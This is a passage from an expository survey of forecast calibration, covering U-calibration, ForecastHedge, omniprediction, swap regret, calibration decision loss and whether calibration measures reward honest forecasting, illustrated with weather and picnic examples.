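| Running average, wet half then dry half | about 0.35 × T | at most 2 |

The running average did well here because the weather changed only once. If wet and dry days alternate, its forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5 every second day and exactly 0.5 on the others. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, use such a sequence to prove that the running average's regret can be proportional to T.

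Every other forecaster who doesn't randomise has the same weakness. An adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, which drives up regret as well as the ECE. A user with a threshold of 0.5 then loses 0.5 in every round, while acting on the base rate never gives a net loss, so the regret after T rounds is at least T/2.

### ForecastHedge

Kleinberg and colleagues' forecasting algorithm, ForecastHedge, adds the right amount of noise to the running average. It borrows from Hedge, a standard method for choosing repeatedly from the same set of actions. Hedge picks each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the total is what that action would have earned so far. The number η controls how quickly Hedge reacts, and Kleinberg and colleagues set it to 1/√T.

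For a user with threshold v, betting on the event earns x − v and betting against it earns v − x, where x is the outcome. Suppose t − 1 rounds have passed and the event happened in a fraction x̂ of them. Betting against it would have earned (t − 1)(v − x̂) in total, and betting on it would have earned minus that amount. Hedge would therefore bet against the event with probability

S(η(t − 1)(v − x̂)), where S(z) = e^z/(e^z + e^−z).

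This probability rises smoothly with v, so it can serve as a cumulative distribution function. ForecastHedge draws its forecast p from this distribution, so for every v, the chance that p is at or below v equals the expression above. A user with threshold v bets against the event when p is below v. The user's bets therefore have exactly the probabilities that Hedge would have chosen, without the user knowing about Hedge or the forecaster knowing v.

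In practice, the forecaster says 0.5 in the first round. In round t, the forecaster draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes

x̂ + (√T/(2(t − 1))) × ln(u/(1 − u)),

and announces the result, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if it falls outside that range. Take T = 10,000 and suppose that it has rained on 40 percent of the first 1,000 days. The next forecast will fall below the organiser's threshold of 0.3 with probability 0.12 and above the picnicker's threshold of 0.7 with probability 0.0025. After 5,000 days at the same frequency, half of all forecasts would be within 0.011 of 0.4.

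The usual analysis of Hedge bounds the expected regret of a threshold user by (ln 2)/η + ηT/2. The first term comes from starting undecided and adjusting slowly, and the second comes from reacting to chance fluctuations. With η = 1/√T, they add up to about 1.2√T. A user with bounded utilities and any number of actions has expected regret of at most twice that, 2.4√T, which is 0.0024 per round over a million rounds, compared with 0.04 from Foster and Vohra's guarantee for the ECE.

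No forecaster can guarantee every user regret of a lower order than √T. If fair coin tosses decide the outcomes, a user with a threshold of 0.5 expects to earn nothing whatever the forecasts are. But one side of the bet will have won more often, and betting on that side every time would have earned about 0.4√T on average.

The user could also add the noise. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study decision-makers, such as traders and inventory planners, who act on a model's predictions of the next item in a sequence. They prove that for any such model, some user who always takes the best-looking action loses a fixed amount per round on some sequence of outcomes. A user who instead chooses at random, giving better-looking actions a higher probability, and relies on predictions close to the running average has a total regret of at most order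 √T log T over T rounds. ForecastHedge is more useful to the public because readers don't have to choose their actions at random.

### More than two outcomes

For forecasts of sun, cloud or rain, checking each outcome separately is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a record in which the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for each of three outcomes, but a user whose utilities range from 0 to 6 loses 3 in one round out of nine compared with acting on the base rates. Threshold scores also have no simple counterpart. With four or more outcomes, no family of scoring rules with finitely many parameters can generate all the other scoring rules as mixtures, if the rules vary reasonably smoothly with the parameters. An evaluator can still compute the U-calibration error of a finished record efficiently by solving an optimisation problem.

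Low regret for every user remains possible because, under every proper rule, the best single forecast for any collection of outcomes is their average. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm for K outcomes adds a random number between 0 and √T to the observed count of each outcome, then forecasts the resulting proportions. Its expected regret is of order K√T. Luo and colleagues draw the added numbers from a distribution that makes small values more likely, which lowers the regret to at most 4√(KT). They also construct a rule under which every forecaster can be forced to a regret of order √(KT), so no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

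### The unluckiest user

When a forecaster randomises, a guarantee about regret can limit either the expected regret under each threshold score or the expected value of the largest regret under any of them. Suppose the event happens in half of the rounds, and the forecaster tosses a coin once to choose between saying 0.1 every time and saying 0.9 every time. Saying 0.1 produces a regret of almost 0.8 per round under scores with thresholds just above 0.1, and saying 0.9 produces the same regret under scores with thresholds just below 0.9. No threshold score gives positive regret for both forecasts, so the expected regret under each score is at most 0.4 per round. But whichever way the coin lands, the regret under some score is almost 0.8 per round.

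Among the threshold scores, then, the maximum expected regret is almost 0.4 and the expected maximum regret is almost 0.8. The maximum expected regret is the right guarantee for a user who exists before the coin toss. When it covers all bounded proper rules, some papers call it the pseudo-U-calibration error. The expected maximum is the one that concerns an evaluator, who looks for the worst-off user after the draws are over. (Paying forecasters for a low value is a separate matter, because an honest forecast does not always minimise it.)

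For yes-or-no events, ForecastHedge also limits the expected maximum regret over users. The regret at v depends only on how many events and non-events had a forecast below v. If the outcomes are fixed in advance, the forecasts are independent random draws, since each depends only on past outcomes. By a classical result in statistics, the share of n independent draws that fall below v is within about 1/√n of its expected value for all v at once. Chance can therefore add only O(√T) to the largest regret of any user.

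With more than two outcomes, the guarantees of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues limit only the maximum expected regret across all users with bounded utilities. Luo and colleagues also limit the expected maximum regret for families of rules that a fairly small number of representatives can approximate, but leave the general case open. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two measures hardly matters in practice.

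### Lower regret for gradual losses

Regret of order √T is unavoidable for some users but unnecessarily high for others. Under the Brier score and every other rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, the running average has regret of order log T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14. Luo and colleagues prove that no forecaster can do better than order log T under the Brier score.

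Such rules spread their weight over many thresholds, so a user with a single threshold does not benefit from them. They describe a whole population of users, or one person with finely graded choices, such as a farmer who decides how many trays to cover.

ForecastHedge doesn't achieve this lower rate. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an event that never happens. In each of the first √T rounds after the opening one, ForecastHedge announces a forecast of exactly 1 with probability at least 0.12. Over a million rounds, those forecasts add at least 119 to the expected Brier total, while forecasting the running average of past outcomes would be exactly right in every round after the first.

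The noise is proportional to √T/(t − 1), which is too large early in a long record. In a record of a million rounds, the forecasts around round 100 are practically coin tosses between 0 and 1. Noise adds its variance to the expected Brier score, and these early variances sum to about √T. For yes-or-no events, Frongillo and colleagues replace √T with √t, so that the noise depends on the number of rounds so far instead of the total. The variance in round t is then about 1/t, and the sum is of order log T. Threshold users still behave as if they were running Hedge, with an η that shrinks over time, and that version of Hedge also has a regret of order √T.

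For K outcomes, Frongillo and colleagues needed a more complicated kind of noise, and their bound for general rules grew faster with K than necessary. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration*, achieves the best possible growth rate with a simpler method. For yes-or-no events such as rain, the method amounts to giving each past day a random weight and forecasting the rainy days' share of the total weight. After 40 wet days and 60 dry ones, the forecast averages 0.4 and typically differs from that by about 0.05. If it has never rained, the forecast is 0.

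The method can be run without knowing the number of rounds, T, in advance. Its expected regret is at most 4√(KT) under every bounded proper rule, and at most 2.5 × (1 + ln T) under the Brier score, which is about 37 over a million rounds. Dewasurendra proves these bounds only for the maximum expected regret. For yes-or-no events with outcomes fixed in advance, Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about luck should carry over, since it requires only independent draws.

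### Is the base rate a good enough benchmark?

ForecastHedge protects every user without using any information about the weather. But a low U-calibration error, like a low ECE, guarantees only that users did no worse than if they had relied on the base rate. That is a weak guarantee for anyone who could have made a better forecast by looking at the sky.

A stronger test can start from an existing forecaster. Fichtl and colleagues point out that calibeating that forecaster for many users at once is U-calibration within each group of days on which it gave the same forecast. The new forecasts then do as well for every user with bounded utility, apart from the regret within the groups, as the old ones would have done after perfect recalibration in hindsight.

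Omniprediction sets a more ambitious target, which is to nearly match the best predictor in a class whose members use information about each case. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with medical examples. The same estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease might decide whether they may go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and mistakes in these two decisions do very different amounts of harm. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves every loss in some family. Someone with a particular loss takes the action that would be best if the predictions were true probabilities, and does almost as well as if they had used the best predictor in the class for that loss.

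Training a model for a single loss doesn't protect every user. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, determine a patient's risk, which is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with threshold v should act when (1 − v)x₁ is greater than vx₂, so each threshold requires a dividing line with a different slope. The other lines can't be recovered from the best line for one threshold alone, and recalibrating that line's scores doesn't help because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged.

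Gopalan and colleagues use multicalibration, a concept from fairness research that requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of people as well as overall. They prove that a predictor with this property is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. The drawback is that this approach needs a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that even a later method, which replaced multicalibration with weaker conditions, needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε^10 to come within ε of the target, compared with 1/ε² for a single known loss. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is ten billion examples instead of a hundred.

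Okoroafor and colleagues make the test less demanding by considering an imaginary world in which outcomes occur with the predicted probabilities. In that world, a user who trusts the predictions can't do better by using any other predictor. This conclusion holds in the real world, up to a small error, if the user's loss and the competing predictor's loss are each about the same in both worlds. The competitor's loss meets this condition if the forecast errors are uncorrelated with a quantity computed from the competitor's predictions. The user's loss meets it if the losses that actually occurred match the ones the forecasts implied.

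Okoroafor and colleagues call this second requirement proper calibration. To check it, an evaluator takes each threshold in turn, adds up outcome minus forecast over the rounds with forecasts below it, and subtracts the same sum for the rounds with forecasts above it. The largest result in absolute value is within a factor of 2 of the largest gap between any bounded user's actual and implied losses.

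Proper calibration is weaker than ordinary calibration but stronger than U-calibration. The running average fails it on the wet and dry halves, because the forecasts average about 0.85 and it rains on only half the days. Going by these forecasts, the picnicker would expect to lose about 670 over the thousand days, but the actual loss is 500. A forecaster can still guarantee a proper calibration error of O(√(T log T)), which is better than any guarantee possible for the ECE. With a finite list of competing predictors and losses, the same approach produces an omnipredictor whose regret is also close to √T, about the same as for one known loss.

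This does not extend to every bounded user at once. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove that an adversary can force a regret of at least T/12 even if the only competitors are two formulas. Before each forecast, everyone sees a number x, and the formulas predict x and x + 1/4. Coin tosses decide the outcomes, but the adversary chooses each new x by a kind of binary search, moving down after an event and up after a non-event. Some threshold therefore always lies below every x followed by an event and above every x followed by a non-event. The first formula is perfect for a user with that threshold, and the second is perfect for a user whose threshold is 1/4 higher. A forecaster who copies one formula gives the other user forecasts that are no better than guesses, and nobody knows until the end which user the evaluator will ask about.

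The impossibility depends on thresholds at arbitrarily precise positions and on an adversary who exploits them. Liu and colleagues achieve a regret of about T^(1/3) simultaneously for every rule in a large family that includes the Brier and logarithmic scores, and prove that this rate is optimal. If the cases come from a fixed distribution instead of an adversary, Okoroafor and colleagues can learn an omnipredictor for all bounded proper rules, provided the competing predictors are not too complex. If the competing predictors can announce only a fixed list of values, such as whole percentages, a forecaster can again keep every bounded user's regret to about √T.

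## What can users still lose by taking forecasts at face value, and can a finite record show it?

Users can do at least as well as they would with the base rate and still lose by taking forecasts at face value. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the forecaster says 3/4 before every wet day and 1/4 before every dry one. Users with thresholds between 1/4 and 3/4 choose correctly every day. Everyone else acts the same way whatever the forecast, as they would using the base rate of 1/2. No user has positive regret, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the forecasts are badly calibrated, because it never rains after a forecast of 1/4 and always rains after one of 3/4. Some users who ignore the difference between the two forecasts would do better if they corrected for this. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use this record to argue for a stricter standard.

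The organiser who can rent a canopy for 0.1 or hire a marquee for 0.3 ends up with a canopy on every dry day and a marquee on every wet one. This costs 0.2 a day on average, less than the 0.3 a day of always hiring the marquee, which is the best choice for someone who knows only the base rate. But the canopies were never needed, and doing nothing on dry days would have reduced the average cost to 0.15.

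### Swap regret

The difference of 0.05 a day is the organiser's swap regret. A user's swap regret is the most they could have gained, in hindsight, by following a fixed rule for replacing or keeping each action, such as replacing a canopy with nothing and keeping a marquee. The rule must be the same for all days on which the user took the same action. Ordinary regret compares the user's choices only with taking one action every day, the one that suits the base rate, so it is never larger than swap regret.

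In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra linked swap regret to calibration. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who takes them at face value has swap regret. If it rains on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.3, the best action for a probability of 0.3 is also the best single action for those days, so replacing it cannot help. Conversely, if the frequency differs from the forecast, a user who names a probability and receives its Brier penalty has swap regret, because naming the frequency would have given a lower penalty.

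Swap regret matters most when outcomes depend on what other people do. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, recall that if every player in a repeated game has no swap regret, the record of their joint play is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player who knows only their own move would gain by changing it. Low regret against the base rate doesn't guarantee this. The weather doesn't react to picnickers, so this reason for wanting low swap regret doesn't apply to weather forecasts. Their users can still lose more than necessary, but someone who kept a record of the forecasts could avoid much of that extra loss by recalibrating them.

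### Calibration decision loss

Swap regret can also miss a real loss. On the record above, the farmer with a threshold of 0.03 covers the raisins every day. Replacing "cover" with "leave uncovered" would ruin the raisins on every wet day, so the farmer's swap regret is zero. But if the forecaster had said 0 instead of 1/4, the farmer would have saved 0.03 on half the days.

Hu and Wu therefore ask how much a user would gain if each forecast value were replaced by how often the event happened when that value was forecast. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain for any user. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, which halves every loss, and they divide by the number of rounds. The figures below for CDL, ECE and U-calibration error follow this convention unless they are totals.

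On the record with forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4, the user who loses most chooses each day between a sure payment of just over 0.75 and a bet on wet or dry weather that pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Taken at face value, either forecast gives the bet an expected payoff of 0.75, so this user always takes the sure payment. With recalibrated forecasts, they would bet every day and always win. Their gain from recalibration approaches 0.25 as the sure payment approaches 0.75, and no user can gain more, so the CDL is 0.25.

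This user always takes the same action and has no swap regret either. But suppose the sure payment comes in two versions, one slightly better on dry days and the other slightly better on wet days. The user then takes a different version at each forecast, and a list of replacements can replace each version with the right bet. In this way, any gain from recalibration becomes swap regret for a user with enough actions, so the CDL is also the largest swap regret of any user.

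### How CDL compares with the ECE

In another of Hu and Wu's examples, half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6. It rains 20 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.4 and 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.2. A user who gets 1 for matching the weather, by carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, has a threshold of 0.5. This user leaves the umbrella at home whether the forecast is 0.4 or 0.2, and carries it whether the forecast is 0.6 or 0.8, so they lose nothing by taking the miscalibrated forecasts at face value.

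Other users do lose, however. A user who can choose between a sure payment of just over 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 will always take the sure payment, though the bet would have won 80 percent of the time. The CDL of this record is therefore 0.2, the same as the ECE. The ECE overstates the loss for the umbrella carrier but not for the worst-off user.

The ECE can be much larger than the CDL when the errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds a forecaster uses 100 different values equally often, and every forecast is 0.01 too high. A user with one threshold makes a wrong choice only if the threshold lies between a forecast and the event's frequency at that forecast, which happens for about one value in 100. The loss in each of those rounds is also small, because the frequency is within 0.01 of the threshold. The ECE is 0.01, but Hu and Wu show that the CDL is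 at most 0.0008.

| Record | ECE | U-calibration error | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 before dry days, 3/4 before wet days | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for a frequency of 0.2, 0.6 for a frequency of 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 or 1, right 80 percent of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The ten-day record | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 values, each 0.01 too high | 0.01 | at most 0.0008 | 0.0001 to 0.0008 |

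For every record,

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The CDL is at most twice the ECE, which is the bound of four times the ECE from Kleinberg and colleagues with the stakes halved. It is at least the square of the ECE, because a user whose loss is the Brier penalty gains the average squared gap between forecast and frequency from recalibration, and that is at least the square of the average gap. For an ECE of 0.01, these limits allow a CDL from 0.0001 to 0.02. An evaluator can calculate the CDL exactly by solving an optimisation problem over all scoring rules, or more easily estimate it to within a factor of 2 by checking one threshold at a time.

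### Keeping CDL low without knowing the future

CDL can be much smaller than ECE, and Hu and Wu prove that a forecaster can guarantee a low CDL even though an adversary can force a high ECE. Their forecaster keeps the expected total CDL over T rounds to O(√T log T) against any adversary, while no method can guarantee an ECE below about T^0.544. Coin tosses force a CDL of order √T, so only the logarithmic factor could be improved.

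Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values, 1,000 times each, in a million rounds, and the observed frequency at each value differs from the forecast by 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, roughly what chance alone would produce. The total ECE is about 32,000, worse than the 10,000 from Foster and Vohra's method. But only forecasts within 0.032 of the threshold, about 63 of the 1,000 values, affect a user with a single threshold. That user's total loss is at most about 2,000, and no other bounded user loses more than about twice that.

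The forecasts will not usually be spread so evenly, and the logarithm comes from the uneven cases. If the observed frequency for a group of n identical forecasts differs from the forecast by 1/√n, and the forecast is a distance d from the threshold, the group adds at most a constant times √n − nd to the loss, and √n − nd is at most 1/(4d) for every n. The distances increase in equal steps along the grid, so the sum of these bounds over all the groups behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows logarithmically.

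The remaining step is to keep every group's error near √n. Hu and Wu refine an algorithm by Noarov and colleagues that uses two imaginary bettors for each forecast value. One wins when forecasts near that value are too high, and the other wins when they are too low. A standard learning method divides a stake among the bettors according to their past winnings. The forecaster then draws its forecast at random from a distribution chosen so that the combined bet wins almost nothing on average, whether or not the event happens. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists. The learning method ensures that the combined bet does nearly as well as any single bettor, so no bettor can win much more than √n in total, and no group's error can be much larger than that.

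Roth and Shi protect users in a similar way, but control the errors over intervals instead of single values. The forecasts that lead a user to a given action form an interval. If the average forecast in that interval equals the frequency of the event there, no other single action would have been better over those rounds. Roth and Shi keep the error in every interval to about √T. Adding up the intervals for all the user's actions limits total swap regret to order |A|√(T log T), where |A| is the number of actions. This limit is good for the farmer who either covers the raisins or doesn't. For a farmer who chooses how many of 1,000 trays to cover, it exceeds a million over a million rounds and so guarantees nothing. Hu and Wu's limit is the same for both farmers.

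Hu and Wu's method covers only yes-or-no events, while Roth and Shi also treat forecasts of several quantities at once. For two quantities, they keep swap regret to about T^(5/8) times the number of actions. For more than two, they guarantee about T^(2/3), provided the forecaster knows a limit on the number of actions and users choose actions at random, favoring those that look better. Previous methods based on calibration had rates that approached T as the number of quantities grew.

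For users with finely graded choices, such as the one whose loss is the Brier penalty, a forecaster can keep total swap regret below √T. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) gives a method with total swap regret of about T^(1/3) for every rule with a smooth enough curve, including the logarithmic score. Hart's argument about rounding forecasts to N values explains the exponent. The squared rounding errors add up to about T/N². In a group of n rounds with the same forecast, chance adds a squared error of roughly 1/n per round, or about 1 per group and N in total. The two sums are equal when N is T^(1/3).

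At a million rounds, T^(1/3) is only 100, but the logarithmic factors in the guarantees raise this to several hundred for the Brier score and several thousand for the logarithmic score, ignoring constants. The improvement doesn't extend to users with a single threshold, for whom Luo and colleagues guarantee only about T^(2/3), worse than Hu and Wu's rate.

### Why a sample can't reveal the loss

So far the CDL has described a finished record. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a forecaster needs to know what will happen on other days, and a record's CDL can be a very poor guide to that. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a perfect forecaster. Each day's chance of rain is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster announces exactly that number.

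In practice no forecast repeats, so recalibrating the record replaces each forecast with its outcome. The user with the Brier penalty would gain (p − x)² each day, which is at least 1/9 and averages about 0.24. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however long the record is, even though the forecasts have no fault to correct.

More data doesn't help, because the record could have come from a second forecaster whose numbers look the same but whose later decimals secretly encode the outcome. This forecaster is badly miscalibrated, since after every forecast the event is certain to happen or certain not to. But if no number appears twice, the evaluator sees the same distribution of forecasts and outcomes from both forecasters and can't tell them apart.

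Bairaktari and colleagues use the example to prove that no measure can both stay at or above the swap regret of every user who takes the forecasts at face value and tend to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster as the samples grow. The first requirement applies to every record, including the sample from the perfect forecaster. One user's swap regret on that sample is at least 1/9, so the measure must be at least 1/9 as well.

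An evaluator must therefore compromise. They can ignore some of the ways users could have improved their decisions, or measure all of swap regret but ask users to respond to forecasts a little less literally.

### Counting only some corrections

Rossellini and colleagues took the first approach in 2025 with the cutoff calibration error. For each interval of forecasts, such as 0.3 to 0.45, the evaluator adds up the differences between outcome and forecast, takes the absolute value of the total, and divides by the number of forecasts, T. The cutoff calibration error is the largest result over all intervals. An interval contains many forecasts even when no two are equal, so the error on a sample is within about 1/√T of the true value.

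These are the same interval errors that Roth and Shi control, so a user's swap regret is at most proportional to the number of actions times the cutoff error. The cutoff error also limits the gain from any correction that keeps the forecasts in order, such as lowering all the high forecasts, but it can miss corrections that change the order.

Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values equally often, and the outcome frequencies are alternately 0.05 above and below the forecasts. In any interval the errors cancel, apart from at most one value, so the cutoff error is only 0.00005, while the ECE is 0.05. The user with the Brier penalty would gain 0.05² = 0.0025 per round from recalibration, 50 times the cutoff error. Real forecasters seldom err so regularly, but an evaluator who uses the cutoff error has to assume that they don't. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this assumption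 about the forecaster is hard to check, while users can always change their own behaviour.

### Asking users to blur the forecasts

The simplest change is for all users to round forecasts down to a multiple of 1/m before acting. Their loss then depends only on the calibration of the rounded forecasts. Because rounded forecasts repeat, an evaluator can use twice their ECE as an upper bound on the loss. As in Hart's argument, the rounding error of about 1/m and the error from chance, about √(m/T), balance when m is about T^(1/3). The measured value for a perfect forecaster is then about T^(−1/3).

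Users can also add random noise to the forecasts, which works when the forecasts are close to calibrated ones. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated, so the smooth calibration error is close to zero. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent makes the wrong choice every day.

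Let ε be the average change that would make the forecasts calibrated, here 0.0001. Hartline and colleagues add noise of typical size s to each forecast. The noise moves the forecasts away from the truth, which adds about s to the error. But it also makes the forecasts hard to distinguish from the calibrated ones nearby, and the remaining difference adds about ε/s. The sum is smallest when s is √ε, so the ECE and the CDL of the noisy forecasts are both of order √ε. In the example, the noise is about 0.01, and the umbrella carrier is right on nearly half of days instead of none.

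Hartline and colleagues prove that no other adjustment of the forecasts does better than order √ε in the worst case, where ε is the smooth calibration error, even if users each choose their own method. No forecaster can guarantee an ε smaller than about T^(−2/3) against an adversary, so starting from forecasts with a low smooth calibration error and then adjusting them guarantees a loss of about T^(−1/3) per round at best. Hu and Wu achieve about T^(−1/2) by aiming for a low CDL directly. The square root also makes measurement less precise. An evaluator can estimate the smooth calibration error to within about T^(−1/2), but has to take its square root to limit users' losses, and the estimate is then only good to about T^(−1/4).

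Bairaktari and colleagues' soft-binned CDL combines rounding with the CDL. Each forecast moves at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. With m = 4, a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. The evaluator then calculates roughly the CDL of the rounded forecasts, ignoring errors of up to 1/m because rounding alone could cause them. A finer grid reveals more miscalibration but leaves fewer forecasts at each point. For each m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, the evaluator takes the larger of 1/m and the measured loss. The soft-binned CDL is the smallest of these values.

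Users can tell how much to round from the soft-binned CDL alone. If it is 0.03, they round to multiples of 1/64 in the same random way and take the best action for the rounded forecast. Their swap regret is then at most 2 × 0.03 + 2/64, or about 0.09, whatever their goals and however many actions they have. In general, their swap regret is at most four times the soft-binned CDL.

The estimate is accurate for the same reason that Hu and Wu's forecaster succeeds. Chance errors in most groups don't affect a user whose threshold is far from those groups' forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, the error from chance is therefore about m/T instead of √(m/T), and a grid with about √T points keeps both this error and the rounding error near 1/√T. No measure that protects all users can have an estimation error of lower order than 1/√T, even if users may respond as they like. If the outcomes are coin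 tosses and every forecast is 0.5, some user will have a swap regret of that order by chance alone.

The table compares the measures by their typical value on a sample of T forecasts from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The last column ignores constants, except in the first row.

| Measure | Who has a guarantee | Typical value | At a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | everyone, at face value | doesn't shrink | at least 0.11 |
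| Square root of the smooth calibration error | everyone who adds noise | T^(−1/4) | 0.032 |
| Binned ECE | everyone who rounds | T^(−1/3) | 0.010 |
| Soft-binned CDL | everyone who rounds | T^(−1/2) log T | 0.014 |
| Cutoff calibration error | only for corrections that keep the order | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |

The cutoff error can also protect everyone who adjusts their response, but only if evaluators raise it to a power of at most 2/3, which brings the rate back to T^(−1/3). The soft-binned CDL has the best rate among the measures that protect all users, but that rate includes a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, it overtakes binned ECE only beyond about 24 million forecasts, so comparing them at ordinary sample sizes requires experiments.

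Bairaktari and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 500 artificial cases and measured its miscalibration on samples of 1,000. They repeated this for four versions of the true relationship, from a straight line to a U shape that the model could not represent. The soft-binned CDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of the four. For the straight line it was 0.016 ± 0.003, against 0.043 ± 0.011 for binned ECE and 0.030 ± 0.012 for the cutoff error. For the U shape, the cutoff error and the smooth calibration error varied less than the soft-binned CDL.

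These results favour the soft-binned CDL less than they seem to, because the measures have different scales. Binned ECE, which Bairaktari and colleagues define with the factor of 2 included, is already a limit on the loss of users who round, while the soft-binned CDL must be multiplied by up to 4 to give a limit. For the straight line, the average limit is 0.043 from binned ECE and about 0.06 from the soft-binned CDL. For the U shape, the limits are 0.064 and about 0.28. On these samples, binned ECE gave the lower limit in all four versions, though a less stable one.

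Bairaktari and colleagues also checked whether each measure rises and falls with the swap regret of one user, who had a threshold of 0.35 and did not round. For the fitted model, every measure except the smooth calibration error tracked this regret across 200 versions of the true relationship. They then replaced each of the model's forecasts p with 1 − p, so that correcting the forecasts required reversing their order. The cutoff error no longer tracked the user's regret, although it still exceeded it. The soft-binned CDL tracked the regret moderately well, and the ECE tracked it best.

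### What a cautious user should do

A user may know only that the forecasts pass some weaker test of calibration. Suppose the forecaster promises that every frequency is within 0.05 of its forecast, and the forecast is 0.02. The true risk of rain is then between 0 and 0.07. If the farmer covers the raisins, the worst case is no risk of rain, which wastes the 0.03 cost of covering. If the farmer leaves them uncovered, the worst case is a risk of 0.07, where the expected loss is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04 more than the cost of covering. A cautious farmer will therefore cover them, though 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.03. Away from 0 and 1, the range extends equally far on both sides of the forecast, so the same reasoning favors following the forecast. Rothblum and Yona (2023) studied choices of this kind, with two outcomes and two actions.

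*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) covers any number of actions and forecasts of several quantities. The user considers every relationship between forecasts and frequencies that is consistent with the forecaster's calibration guarantee, and chooses the policy whose worst-case result is best. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, only one relationship is possible and the user takes them at face value. If there is no guarantee, the user ignores the forecasts and takes the safest action.

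For example, suppose half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, and the forecaster promises only that the event happens half the time overall. For each forecast, a user can take a sure payment of 0.55 or make a bet that pays 1 if it is right. If the user takes the forecasts at face value and bets on the more likely outcome, each bet seems to be worth 0.6. But the promise would still hold if the event always happened after 0.4 and never after 0.6, in which case every bet would lose, so the cautious choice is the sure payment. In general, Kiyani and colleagues show that the user should replace each forecast with the least favourable probability consistent with the promise, which they calculate by solving an optimisation problem, and take the best action for that probability.

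Decision calibration, a fairly weak condition, is enough to make taking forecasts at face value the best policy again. It requires that, for each of the user's actions, the average forecast on the occasions when the user takes that action equals the frequency of the event on those occasions. A user who follows such forecasts gets, on average, exactly the utility that the forecasts imply, whatever the true relationship between forecasts and event frequencies. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other policy does better. So no policy can guarantee more than following the forecasts.

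On the record with forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4, the farmer's situation meets this condition, because the raisins are covered every day, the average forecast is 1/2 and it rains half the time. A farmer who knows only this should keep covering the raisins, although the full record would show that covering them is unnecessary on half the days. The organiser with the canopy has no such assurance, because on canopy days the forecast is 1/4 but it never rains.

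Models that predict quantities often satisfy a different condition without special effort. Their errors are uncorrelated with their predictions if the last step of the model is linear and training minimises squared error. Kiyani and colleagues derived the cautious policy for this condition and tested it with a small neural network on two data sets. The cautious policy did better than taking the predictions at face value when the data changed in a way that preserved the condition, and only mildly worse when the data did not change.

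## Do these measures reward an honest forecaster?

The last few sections took each record as given, so the forecaster's reasons for choosing the numbers in it didn't matter. Those reasons become important once forecasters know how the evaluator will grade them. A forecaster who knew that the chance of rain was 0.2 on some days and 0.8 on others expected a lower ECE from saying 0.5 every day than from reporting the true chances. Haghtalab and colleagues examined seven calibration measures and found that a forecaster can lower the expected penalty under all of them by misreporting.

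### Truthful, complete and sound

Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the probability of every possible sequence of T outcomes. An honest forecaster reports the resulting probability of each next event, while a strategic one may report any number. (Randomising doesn't help a strategic forecaster, because the expected penalty is then an average over fixed strategies, and the best of those does at least as well.)

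A measure is truthful if honesty gives the lowest possible expected penalty, whatever the probabilities are. It is approximately truthful if the honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than a constant times the lowest possible one. The truthfulness gap is the difference between the honest forecaster's expected penalty and the best strategic forecaster's on the same events. Papers write the gap as a pair, with the strategic forecaster's penalty first. A 0–Ω(√T) gap means that on some events a strategic forecaster gets 0 and an honest one gets at least a constant times √T.

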